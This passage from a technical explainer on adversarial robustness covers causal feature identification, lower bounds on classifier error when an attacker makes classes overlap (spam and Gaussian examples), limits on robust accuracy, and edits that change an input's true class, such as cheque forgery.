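CausalDiff's training objective does not require an exact match either, since it limits how much information $s$ and $z$ can carry. It also penalises information they share, and Zhang and colleagues consider this penalty crucial. Liu and colleagues argue that statistical independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for identifying $s$, because the true features may be correlated.

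More importantly, the theorem's benefits apply when only the frequencies of $s$ and $z$ change. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained models on 0s shifted one way and 1s shifted the other, then tested them on centred digits. An ordinary network got 42.9% right and their basic model got 81.4%. A version of their model that also used unlabelled test images reached 97.6%. The test images combine familiar features in new ways. An attack on pixels changes the image after $s$ and $z$ have produced it, so the theorem does not cover such attacks.

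Their bound on the prediction error also grows with the fourth power of how fast the inferred features can change as the input changes. So even an identified model can be fragile if a small change in pixels causes a large change in $s$.

### The error that remains when classes overlap

Even a classifier that knows the attacker's exact probabilities makes some errors. For each observed input, the best it can do is choose the more probable class, and it is wrong whenever the input belongs to the other one. With two classes, its error rate is

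$$E^* = \sum_{x'} \min\{p(+)\,p(x'|+),\; p(-)\,p(x'|-)\}$$

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them. The probabilities of all inputs sum to 1, so

$$E^* = \frac12\left(1 - \sum_{x'} \left|\,p(+)\,p(x'|+) - p(-)\,p(x'|-)\,\right|\right)$$

The attacker raises this error by making the two terms inside the bars more alike. In the one-word filter with 40% spam, the lowest possible error depends on how often spammers add the word:

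| Share of spam lacking the word to which spammers add it | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 33% to 89% | 40% |
| 100% | 36% |

The error cannot exceed 40%, because spam makes up 40% of messages and a filter that blocks nothing gets only those wrong. The error falls again when spammers put the word in all their spam, because any message without it is then certain to be innocent.

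The error can rise further if the classes are equally common. Suppose a classifier uses a score that follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, and the class averages are 4 apart. An attacker who moves every malicious input a distance $\epsilon$ towards the innocent average makes the lowest possible error

$$E^* = \Phi\left(-\frac{4-\epsilon}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The error is 2.3% with no attack, 6.7% when $\epsilon$ is 1, 15.9% when it is 2, and 50% when it is 4. At that point the score carries no information. Only evidence that the attacker has not disguised, such as a sender's history, can reduce the error.

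A similar limit applies to robust accuracy, the share of images that are classified correctly under every permitted change. Suppose an attacker can turn a certain 4 and a certain 9 into the same image. Whichever label a classifier gives that image, the attack succeeds on at least one of the two originals. If 20 out of 100 test images form 10 such pairs, robust accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

### Edits that change the true class

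The limit on robust accuracy assumes that the original label stays correct, but some edits change the class, such as adding strokes to a 1 until it becomes a 7. A classifier that still labels the image a 1 would count as robust in a standard test, even though that label is now wrong. Evaluators can find such cases by asking people to label the altered images.

In other applications, the original class matters. Suppose a forger changes the first digit on a cheque from a 1 to a 7. The bank needs to know what the customer wrote, but even a perfect digit reader would only report the 7. If 30% of cheque amounts start with 1 and 6% with 7, and forgers change 2% of those 1s to 7s, then 0.6% of all cheques start with a forged 7. A cheque that appears to start with 7 therefore has a 9% chance of having started with 1. The general formula can provide this probability because its $y$ is the class of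 the original input.

The designer has to decide before training which class to predict, because the choice changes what counts as content. If the two versions in a training pair sometimes belong to different classes, the method of von Kügelgen and colleagues treats the class as part of the style and learns to discard it.
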